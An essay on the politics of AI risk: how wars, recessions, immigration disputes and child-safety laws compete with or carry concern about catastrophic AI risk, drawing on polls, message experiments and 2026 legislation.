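Laws followed quickly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images became law in May 2025, after passing the House by 409 votes to 2. In October, California passed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. It took effect in January 2026. Most voters in the Echelon Insights survey supported going further and barring under-16s from using AI.

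People who agree that children need protection can still disagree about how strict the rules should be. On the day he signed California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which he feared would in effect keep minors from using these products at all.

Child safety also affected the larger fight over state AI laws. In July 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the successful effort to remove the moratorium on those laws from the budget bill, partly because it could block protections for children. When Trump later told officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, he told them to exempt child safety laws.

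The cases are more closely related to catastrophic risk than they may seem. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company that can't be sure how its model will treat an unhappy teenager has a small version of the problem researchers worry about in much more capable systems. Few news stories made that connection, and a parent could support all of these laws without having heard of it.

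### Accusations of political bias

Complaints about political bias in AI also concern how developers shape a model's behaviour, but they divide the parties. Many conservatives took up the issue in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google apologised and paused the feature. Liberals had their own example in July 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after a change to its instructions. Neither company seems to have intended the result, but most of the argument was about whose politics the models reflected rather than how poorly developers control them.

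The main policy was an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Many Democrats saw the order as an attempt to impose the government's own views. Another president could cancel it in a day, whereas repealing the TAKE IT DOWN Act would require a vote in Congress.

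This dispute can also bring in unrelated subjects. Anthropic's two restrictions were about weapons and surveillance, and most Republicans shared the worries behind them. After Trump called the company woke, a Republican could reject its position without considering whether AI was ready to choose targets.

### How the three routes compare

News of the Iran war reached the most people, but only a small part of it was about AI. Child safety stories reached fewer people at any one time but probably left a clearer impression of AI as a danger, because each one centred on a chatbot. Immigration news had a large audience, but that audience saw almost nothing about AI.

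The routes also differ in how long they last. War news fades unless something renews it, as court rulings and the unpublished inquiry have done here. Rivalry with China has no obvious end and gives officials a reason to talk about AI in any year. Child safety may hold ordinary voters' attention longest, since there are always new parents, products and lawsuits. Laws with deadlines and penalties will also keep regulators focused on it after reporters have moved on.

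Of these topics, war is the most closely related to catastrophic AI risk, because people discussing autonomous weapons are already asking how much lethal power to give a machine and whether anyone could stop it. Child safety involves harm on a smaller scale, but it raises the question of whether developers can make a model behave as they intend. The use of AI in immigration enforcement is relevant mainly to the danger of a government using AI to gain lasting power over people. The visa dispute has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

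## What AI risk gains and loses by joining larger issues

When AI becomes part of a larger issue, people hear more about AI but may hear less about catastrophic risk. Campaigners disagree about whether to encourage this. Some think catastrophic risk has too few supporters to get laws passed without allies. Others, including the policy writer Anton Leicht, expect the allies' priorities to determine what the laws contain. Broad alliances seem better at stopping a policy than at designing one. In one large experiment, a warning about AI made people want more government action but did not make them more willing to sign a petition.

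### Attention to AI and attention to catastrophic risk

In the earlier example of attachment, AI had a share s of the news. A crisis then took a share c, and a fraction a of the crisis coverage was also about AI. AI gained coverage if a was larger than s.

Following catastrophic risk takes two more quantities. Let q be the part of ordinary AI coverage that concerns catastrophic risk, and r the part of attached coverage, meaning crisis stories about AI, that does. Before the crisis, catastrophic risk has a share sq of the news. Afterwards it has:

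sq(1 − c) + acr

The change is c(ar − sq), so catastrophic risk gains only if ar > sq.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI starts with 4 per cent of the news. A cost-of-living crisis then takes up 30 per cent, and one crisis story in ten also counts as an AI story because it mentions data centres. A tenth of ordinary AI stories concern catastrophic risk, but only 2 per cent of the crisis stories that mention data centres do.

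| Share of all news | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| AI outside the crisis | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| AI within the crisis | 0% | 3.0% |
| All AI coverage | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Coverage of AI rises by 45 per cent, but coverage of catastrophic risk falls by 15 per cent. To prevent that fall, 4 per cent of the stories that attach AI to larger issues would have to concern catastrophic risk.

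A war can also do the reverse, reducing coverage of AI but increasing coverage of catastrophic risk. If a war takes the same 30 per cent of stories, perhaps only 3 per cent of those concern AI, but a fifth of the AI stories are about whether people could lose control of it. AI coverage then falls to 3.7 per cent of all stories, and coverage of catastrophic risk rises to 0.46 per cent.

These calculations probably make attachment look slightly better than it is, because a crisis is likely to cut features on long-term risk more than other AI stories. They also give a passing mention of extinction the same weight as a whole article about it. To estimate q and r for a real crisis, researchers would have to read a sample of stories and record how much of each was about catastrophic risk.

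### The case for attachment

Supporters of tying AI risk to larger issues begin with the argument that few people will campaign about catastrophic risk alone. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* also says that few people will campaign about catastrophic risk alone, and adds that organisers have found it much easier to mobilise people against local data centres.

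Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that arguments about safety will never match the industry's money and influence without organised constituencies behind them. He expects large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these issues are symptoms of the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, the enormous, unchecked power of a few investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, calls the other issues "side roads" to the same destination.

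A broad alliance is especially useful for blocking a proposal, because its members don't have to agree on an alternative. Even Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, accepts this. The opponents of pre-emption in 2025 ranged from artists in Nashville to people who expect AI to kill everyone, and their shared dislike of the proposal was enough.

Some of the proposed allies have been opponents, however. The national politicians whom supporters of joining AI risk to larger issues most often hope to work with are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Understanding AI describes a Democratic primary in North Carolina in which a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, backed Representative Valerie Foushee against a challenger endorsed by Sanders. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who proposed an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024,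 ran for Congress against a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez.

### Which messages people respond to

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested whether other subjects do persuade more people. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating question would let them call every message important.

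Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so their wording seems to have mattered least. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the test, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such a weapon, built with the help of AI, would also be a catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that people ignore every catastrophic risk. People may find a danger that involves a familiar weapon easier to take seriously than human extinction.

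The method compares messages only with each other, so a message about jobs could beat the other 17 without making anyone act, and one about extinction could come last and still persuade some people. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

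Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about jobs and children to reduce catastrophic risk as well. If anger over chatbots and suicide led to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous models. They have some evidence that such anger can lead to laws. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of open letters and safety summits, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered the death of Adam Raine.

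The second step is harder. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might stop at shallow measures such as age limits. The laws passed since then have been closer to such measures. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, won't help a regulator find out whether a model could escape human control.

### Leicht's case for quiet compromise

Leicht agrees that AI will become a major political issue, but he thinks this will make AI policy worse. His first premise is that voters will notice that AI is important without being able to see what it does. Its benefits will mostly be slightly faster growth or quicker drug discovery, which few people will credit to AI, while layoffs in one town will be obvious. The most serious risks may give no clear warning. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he added that some companies were already blaming AI for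 layoffs that had little to do with it.

Next, he argues that politicians will link AI to whatever they already campaign on. Sanders has long opposed corporate power, so he came to advocate pausing AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who already criticised large technology companies, began criticising AI companies too. In the 2026 elections, most candidates who mentioned data centres were making a point about prices or corruption, which largely supports his argument.

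Leicht therefore expects support for AI policy to rise and fall with the public mood on these other subjects. If a campaign wins support for AI rules by blaming AI for high prices, it may lose that support when prices stop rising, even though AI is no safer. Public concern about global warming also faded when the heat and drought of 1988 ended. But a law passed while people are angry usually stays in force after they calm down, so shifts in mood are less of a problem for campaigners who can act quickly.

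Leicht also expects policies to become less precise. Allies with different grievances can agree to stop something, but they have to bargain over what to do instead, and each will want its own demands in the bill.

His last premise is that for some policies an approximate version is worse than nothing. He includes international treaties and the regulation of the most advanced models among these policies. For example, strict rules on releasing models could lead companies to use their best ones only in their own laboratories, where the public would have less influence over them.

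The whole argument depends on this premise, which is the hardest to check. If a rough safety law is still better than none, the imprecision is worth accepting. Leicht accepts that people who think catastrophe is very likely may prefer to take the gamble.

He concludes that experts on both sides should settle the precise measures quietly, before voters take an interest. They could even use political spending to persuade candidates to talk about something else. On subjects that are bound to become prominent, such as jobs, he thinks they should prepare sensible proposals that suit the politics. For instance, a politician who wants to make AI companies pay for lost jobs could call for higher corporate income taxes instead of a special tax on the use of AI.

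### Whether quiet compromise is possible

Quiet compromise requires both sides to be willing, but in 2026 the AI industry was spending heavily against candidates who favoured regulation. Advocates of regulation can't match that spending, so making voters care may be their only way to change the companies' minds. Leicht replies that companies should be able to see that refusing a reasonable deal now will bring much harsher rules later from angrier politicians.

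But the quiet talks depend on other people campaigning in public. Companies will fear harsher rules only if they believe the public may demand them, and they would have less reason to believe that if every advocate followed Leicht's advice. He comes close to saying this when he suggests using the threat of populism to force a compromise. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for oversight, as he had hoped, but the Senate's talks on a safety bill still stalled.

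Another objection is that his plan delays the public's say, which he admits troubles him. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to look for a solution during their terms, and that voters can judge the result afterwards. This fairly describes representative government, but it is less convincing when interest groups have paid to keep the subject out of campaigns, because voters will know less about what they are judging. Voters also couldn't reverse a catastrophe at the next election.

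McCoy thinks staying quiet would fail because Congress will eventually deal with AI, and the groups organised by then will influence the law. Leicht worries that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will drop extinction from its demands. But extinction is already a low priority for the public. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

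### An experiment with political messages

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when politicians talk about AI. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and randomly assigned them to read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician, or no statement.

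The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign any of three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement.

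| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise, and that this helps explain why politicians have avoided it. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce willingness to sign, but the pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what critics of AI say, did not significantly reduce it. A campaigner therefore can't infer that warning people about AI would put them off, and there is also no sign that it would recruit them.

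Because the experiment assigned the statements at random, they must have caused the differences between the groups. But the experiment can't show how people respond to warnings about safety, because all three statements and all three petitions were about the economy, and none raised the possibility of losing control of AI. A warning about extinction might move people to act or leave them feeling helpless.

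The effects may also be brief. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy preferences. A single text by an unknown politician is a weak test of what months of campaigning by trusted leaders could do. Most people who offered to sign a petition didn't follow through. Only about 3 per cent of the sample signed on the website, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read.

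The pessimistic statement had most effect on optimists and the optimistic one on pessimists, so opinion became less polarised. Battiston and colleagues suggest this gives parties another reason to avoid AI, because they look for subjects that divide voters. Opinion on AI may be becoming more partisan, however. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found no clear partisan difference in how Americans saw the risk of losing jobs to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

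The experiment's result is compatible with that of the message test, in which jobs came first, because the two studies made different comparisons. Trippenbach and colleagues compared a message about jobs with other messages, and Battiston and colleagues compared one with no message. A message about jobs can do better than the others and still not make people more willing to act.

Another result supports Leicht. Support for regulation, redistribution and education policies rose only slightly, and by similar amounts whichever statement people read, including the optimistic one. Voters who have heard a politician talk about AI may want action without having a clear view of which policies they prefer, which leaves the choice to politicians and organised groups.

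### The proposed moratorium on data centres

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already tried joining AI risk to a larger issue in Congress. On 25 March 2026 they announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, presented the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The findings at the start of the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe people out.

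The halt would last until Congress had passed laws that met all of these conditions:

- The government approves AI products before their release, after checking that they don't threaten people's health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, have the consent of local communities, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

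Supporters of tying AI risk to larger issues can point out that the first condition is a strong safety measure, and that the others give people who have never thought about extinction a reason to vote for it. Nine House Democrats co-sponsored Ocasio-Cortez's version when she introduced it in June.

Leicht calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", and its text has faults that fit that description. Companies couldn't build or upgrade data centres, but they could keep training models in existing ones, so a dangerous model could still appear during the halt. The definition of an AI data centre also covers any facility above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment, which could include a scientific supercomputer. The halt ends only when every condition is met, so a Congress that agreed on safety approval but not on union jobs would have to change the law to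 end it.

News coverage of the bill gave little space to catastrophic risk, which makes it an example of attached coverage with a low r. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) opens with workers, consumers and the environment. Its closest reference to catastrophe is a quotation in which Sanders mentions the future of humanity.

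Even the sponsors' publicity changed. In June, a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced "the future of humanity" in its summary with "long-term economic and social stability". The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), kept the original words, so the policy was the same. One edited press release is weak evidence, but the change is in the direction that Leicht's argument predicts.

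The bill also drew opposition that had little to do with safety. Most legislators in both parties rejected a moratorium, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". A forum post, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, warned that people would associate AI safety with false and partisan claims about data centres, and that opponents could then more easily dismiss all AI regulation as left-wing populism.

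Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that only two potential Democratic presidential candidates, Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna, had expressed support for a data-centre pause. The pollster Adam Carlson called the lack of wider support a big strategic error, because a Republican such as Vice-President JD Vance could take up the cause first.

A demand for a moratorium can also hinder narrower measures. Frank Pallone, the leading Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium at about the time of a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bipartisan bill on who pays for grid upgrades. According to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, his call overshadowed the vote and exposed new divisions over how far to regulate the industry.

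### From data centres to superintelligence

In September Sanders turned directly to catastrophic risk when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Companies would also have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

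Cappelletti wrote for the same news agency as Daly, but his report opens with superintelligence and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who expects an "existential catastrophe". Two articles are weak evidence, but they suggest that politicians can raise r by making catastrophic risk the subject of a bill instead of one condition among many.

In February, the month before he announced the moratorium, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. He was probably already worried about extinction, so the campaign against data centres need not have led him to that concern, though Sherman might argue that it did.

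Leicht's criticisms also apply to this bill. It had little chance in a Republican Congress, and regulators would struggle to decide when a system "exceeds human cognitive ability", since existing models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The three bills before Congress in December set out more precise ways to test and block dangerous models. Sanders may have made those bills seem moderate by comparison, but there is no direct evidence of this.

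In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders used local ballot results on data centres, which he called "an unmistakable message", to argue that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But those voters were deciding whether companies could build near their homes, so a legislator could satisfy them by restricting data centres without acting on superintelligence. Giella also cites a more relevant Politico poll, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll doesn't show, though, that this concern would affect how people vote.

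## What wars, recessions and immigration disputes could do to AI's place through 2030

A long recession would probably distract the public from AI risk more than any other likely event before the end of 2030, because Americans keep naming economic problems for years after a deep recession. A short war or a dispute over immigration usually dominates for weeks or months. But AI also ranked very low in months when none of these was at its peak, so four quiet years would not by themselves make it a leading issue.

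### How each rival has behaved

In January 2008, 38 per cent of Americans told Gallup that an economic issue was the country's most important problem. By February 2009 the share was 86 per cent. The recession ended that June, but the share stayed above 50 per cent until August 2013, more than four years later.

In the pandemic recession, unemployment was even higher, but only 9 to 19 per cent of people named an economic problem from April to December 2020. Many others probably named the virus that had caused the downturn. In 2001, the country was already in recession when the attacks of 11 September took place. Mentions of economic problems similarly fell afterwards, from 39 to 20 per cent, while mentions of terrorism rose from under 1 per cent to 46 per cent in October.

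Public attention to wars varies more. The Iraq war began in March 2003, but the share naming it peaked only in early 2007, at just under 40 per cent, after American casualties had mounted for nearly four years. The war in the Middle East has taken up much less of the public agenda. The share naming it fell from 8 per cent in April 2026 to 3 per cent in July, then rose to 7 per cent in September.

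Concern about immigration rises and falls fastest. According to Gallup, the share of Americans naming it as the nation's top problem rose from 10 per cent in January 2026 to 20 per cent in February, then fell to 14 per cent in March and 11 per cent in April. It was 9 per cent in October. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* links the February jump to the killing of two Americans by immigration officers in Minneapolis. The record is 28 per cent, set in February 2024 after a historic influx of migrants and the collapse of a bipartisan bill in Congress.

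Dissatisfaction with the government also competes with AI for public attention, though less obviously. Mentions of government and poor leadership averaged 10 per cent from 2000 to 2016, 19 per cent under President Biden and 27 per cent in the first year of Trump's second term. Shutdowns pushed them to 33 per cent in October 2013 and 35 per cent in February 2019. People now mention this problem more often than immigration and the Iran war combined, and it can remain prominent without a new crisis.

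### How often recessions and wars begin

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts twelve that began between 1946 and 2025, three of which lasted more than a year. The number of major wars depends on judgement. Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf, Afghanistan, Iraq and Iran make six, and adding Panama, Kosovo, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State makes ten.

If such events begin at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For recessions, λ is 12/80, or 0.15, so the chance of at least one beginning in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is 1 − e^(−0.6), about 45 per cent.

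| Event | Past frequency | Chance of at least one in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, at the rate since 1946 | 12 in 80 years | 45% |
| Recession, at the rate since 1983 | 4 in 43 years | 31% |
| Recession of more than a year | 3 in 80 years | 14% |
| New major war | 6 in 81 years | 26% |
| New war, including smaller ones | 10 in 81 years | 39% |

If recessions and new major wars are unrelated, the chance of getting through the four years with neither is therefore between 41 and 51 per cent. However, a war that raises oil prices can help cause a recession. The figures also do not account for present conditions, such as the risk of more fighting with Iran.

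Public attention to immigration will almost certainly surge again. The share of people naming it reached at least 20 per cent in 2018, 2019, 2024 and 2026.

### The political calendar

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. If Democrats vote together, their 54 senators need six Republicans to end debate on a bill. They need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump, whose term ends on 20 January 2029.

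In this Congress, 2027 is probably the best year for an AI law. The presidential primaries begin early in 2028, and by that autumn most members will be campaigning for the election on 7 November. The next president will have most of 2029 before Congress turns its attention to the midterms of 5 November 2030. If Trump keeps opposing binding rules, 2029 may be the first year Congress and the White House could agree on them.

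The timing of a shock may therefore matter as much as its size. A war in the spring of 2027 would leave lawmakers months to return to a delayed bill. A recession that began late in 2028 would take up the new president's first year, as the financial crisis took up much of Barack Obama's.

Possible presidential candidates are already talking more about technology. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 Democrats who might run. Between January and mid-October 2026, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where it became the second most common subject after jobs and the economy. However, the research was done for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation. The releases on technology also dealt most often with data centres and phone bans in schools. *Democratic political group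 launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a Democratic group has started work on how to answer voters' concerns about AI in 2028.

Herd (2026) argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that people worried about extinction from AI should concentrate on the primaries. He expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so he sees the primaries as voters' chance to choose a candidate who is sincere. A commenter on his post replied that AI would decide few primary votes. The commenter predicted that left-wing Democrats will care more about foreign wars and affordability, and that Vice-President JD Vance will try not to upset either side of his party.

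Herd conceded that AI probably won't be among the top one or two concerns by then, but he thinks it could reach the level of immigration, which would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. On Gallup's October figures, AI would have to rise from 1 to 9 per cent to match immigration.

### A short war

The first months of the Iran war, when it was voters' top issue for about seven weeks, give a fair idea of how another short war would affect public attention. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks voters to name the most important issue in their own words. In mid-March, 26 per cent named Iran or foreign policy and 23 per cent named the economy, down 7 points in two weeks. The war's share was 31 per cent on 20 April, but a week later the economy was ahead again, by 29 to 25 per cent, and by late May it led by 33 to 24.

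In Gallup's surveys, by contrast, economic mentions rose from 25 per cent in February to 32 per cent in March. Respondents could mention both the war and prices. The war also gave people a new economic complaint. Mentions of fuel prices were below half a per cent in every month from October to February, but reached 2 per cent in March and 4 per cent in May.

News about AI risk would probably fall for up to three months in a war like this, with the largest drop in general feature articles. There would be more stories about military AI, including some about whether humans remain in control of it. Higher energy prices could also keep data centres in the news.

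People would probably stay about as worried about AI as before, although one Gallup survey gives some reason for doubt. Gallup asked about 16 domestic problems in March 2026, as the war intensified (*Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*). On average, 43 per cent of people worried "a great deal" about each problem, down from 46 per cent a year earlier and the lowest average since the 38 per cent recorded at the start of the pandemic (Word & Brown, *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds*, 2026). Worry about the economy fell by 9 points and worry about crime by 8, and worry did not rise significantly for any problem.

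Two low points in worry came at the start of two crises, which fits the idea of a finite pool of worry, but the 2026 fall may partly reflect party. Republicans accounted for much of it, and they had another reason to feel better, since their party had held the presidency for a year. If the war had used up people's worry, Democrats' worry should have fallen by a similar amount.

A short war would do little harm to AI legislation unless it came in the last weeks of a session. Anthropic's Mythos announcement changed minds in the administration while the war still ranked first in Napolitan's surveys. Security officials may even be easier to reach during a war.

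If this account is right, coverage of AI risk should recover quickly once a war is no longer the top concern in polls. If coverage is still well below its projected level six months later, either the war did more lasting damage than expected or editors lost interest in AI risk for other reasons. If coverage doesn't fall even in the weeks with the most war news, AI risk is less vulnerable to competing news than climate change was.

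A war with many American deaths could draw much more attention away from AI risk. Mentions of Iraq took almost four years to peak. If a war that began in 2027 followed the same course, it would hold public attention through the presidential election and the next president's first two years.

### A long recession

A long recession is the least likely of the four cases, at about one in seven, but its political effects could last through 2030. If one began in 2027 and public opinion moved as it did after 2008, more than half of Americans would still be naming economic problems at the time of the 2030 midterms.

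In a recession, economic news would take up a larger share of bulletins and front pages. Some coverage of AI would survive because AI companies are important to the stock market. Stories about layoffs and falling share prices would replace stories about what the models can do, and even fewer would be about catastrophic risk.

In a recession, worry about losing control of AI could fall, as concern about climate change did after 2008, even if worry about AI and jobs rose. The US government may be less able to soften a recession than it was in 2020. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) projects total federal debt of about $43 trillion, with interest taking nearly 15 per cent of tax revenue. If debt limited relief, people would feel insecure for longer, as they did after 2008.

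Congress could still pass large laws. In 2009 and 2010, with economic mentions well above half, it passed health reform and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation. The House also passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Many things hurt the climate bill, including opposition from coal-state senators. But its opponents could also call it a cost that a weak economy couldn't bear, while the case for regulating banks was helped by voters blaming them for the crisis.

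A recession could weaken or strengthen the case for AI rules, depending on where it began. If it began in another industry, companies would argue that safety testing was a luxury. If it began with a collapse in AI investment, legislators would have a reason to examine AI companies. Mills and Curi report that House Democrats have already drafted a resolution against bailing those companies out if the "bubble" bursts. But laws written after such a collapse would probably deal with debt and investors' losses. Dodd-Frank regulated the kinds of lending that had just failed, and a financial crisis in AI would not show legislators whether a model could escape human control.

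Comparing states would be the best check on the prediction about concern, as it was for climate change. If unemployment rose much more in Michigan than in Texas but worry about losing control of AI held up equally well in both, the recession would not be reducing that worry. The prediction about the agenda would fail if mentions of the economy stayed above 50 per cent for a year and mentions of technology still rose, without people blaming AI for the downturn.

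### A renewed immigration dispute

Public concern about immigration could surge again at any time, after a rise in border arrivals or another killing by immigration officers. In February 2026 it rose in every group of voters, from 19 to 32 per cent among Republicans, from 8 to 15 among independents and from 5 to 18 among Democrats. Immigration can dominate politics even when voters disagree about what the problem is. Gallup found that Republicans were mostly concerned about illegal immigration and border security, while Democrats were concerned about how federal officers behaved and how immigrants were treated.

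A dispute about deportation would probably reduce AI news sharply for a few weeks, with the effect gone within three months. Concern about AI should hardly change, because the dispute would give people no reason to think AI is safer. Face recognition and surveillance software would get some attention, but too little to make up for the AI stories that editors dropped.

Congress would lose more time if the dispute reached a spending bill. The shutdown over border wall money that began in December 2018 lasted 35 days. The next month, 35 per cent of Americans named the government as the top problem, so some of the effect of an immigration dispute can appear in surveys under another heading. A fight like that in September 2027 would take up weeks when leaders might otherwise bring an AI bill to the floor. Democrats will also want their new committee chairs to investigate immigration enforcement.

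Debate about jobs lost to AI could also turn into debate about immigration. The commenter who disagreed with Herd expects arguments about immigration and H-1B visas to outweigh anger over jobs lost to AI. A software engineer who can't find work could blame AI or foreign workers, and politicians have been blaming foreign workers for decades. If people blame immigration, AI would lose public attention even as the harm grew.

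This account would be weaker if immigration stayed at 20 per cent or more for six months, because it would then compete with AI for attention more as a recession does. It would also be weaker if AI took up a larger share of immigration news than of news in general, perhaps after software led officers to deport a citizen, because immigration would then be drawing attention to AI.

### No large shock

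Without a recession or a new war, AI would have more room on the public agenda, but the economy, the government and immigration already take up most of it in an ordinary month. Mentions of economic problems ranged from 28 to 38 per cent between April and September 2026, when there was no recession. Since 44 per cent of Democrats named the government as a problem in February 2026, complaints about it may fall when Trump leaves office, but that will not happen before 2029.

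News coverage of AI would very likely grow, because the technology is changing fast and candidates want to talk about it. Concern has been rising too, even in the year of the Iran war. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 in 2025 and 27 in 2024. These adults will make up a larger share of the electorate by 2030.

Much of the new attention would still go to prices, jobs and children. Campaign spending in 2026 suggests that it is hard to make AI itself the subject. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Public First and Leading the Future, groups on opposite sides of AI regulation, spent more than $50 million through affiliated committees in nearly 50 races, mostly on advertisements that avoided AI. The groups evidently thought other subjects would win more votes. A few newer groups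 did attack candidates over their records on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, but he also tied AI to jobs and affordability.

Congress would have the most time to pass a law in this case, and other obstacles would be easier to see. If there were no major shock in 2027 and frontier AI bills still failed in the Senate, supporters would find it hard to blame a crowded schedule.

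It would also test the idea that other issues are keeping AI off the public agenda. Suppose that by early 2028 the Iran war had faded, prices were steady, and 8 per cent of Americans named immigration, but only 1 per cent named technology. Competition from other issues would then be a poor explanation for AI's low rank, and a more likely one would be that people don't expect AI to affect them. Technology ranked no higher in the months before the Iran war, which already suggests this.

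### Forecasts for 2028

Predictions of AI's prominence differ greatly, largely because they measure different things. One of the best-known prediction markets is on whether AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028. The writer Scott Alexander opened it in 2023 on Manifold, where people bet play money. Traders put the chance at 80 per cent in December 2025, according to Alexander's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*. Their estimate was 83 per cent in March 2026 and 92 per cent by June, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

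Alexander will settle the bet himself. He plans to weigh how much people talk about each subject in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the "political conversation" each takes up. Traders are therefore partly predicting his opinion, and he wrote in December 2025 that a survey seemed to show AI ahead of abortion. One trader objected that the survey had listed AI as an option, and guessed that an open question would give about 1 per cent for AI and 10 per cent for abortion. The guess was right about AI, but Gallup's figure for abortion in October 2026 was also 1 per cent. AI could therefore match abortion even if few people care about either.

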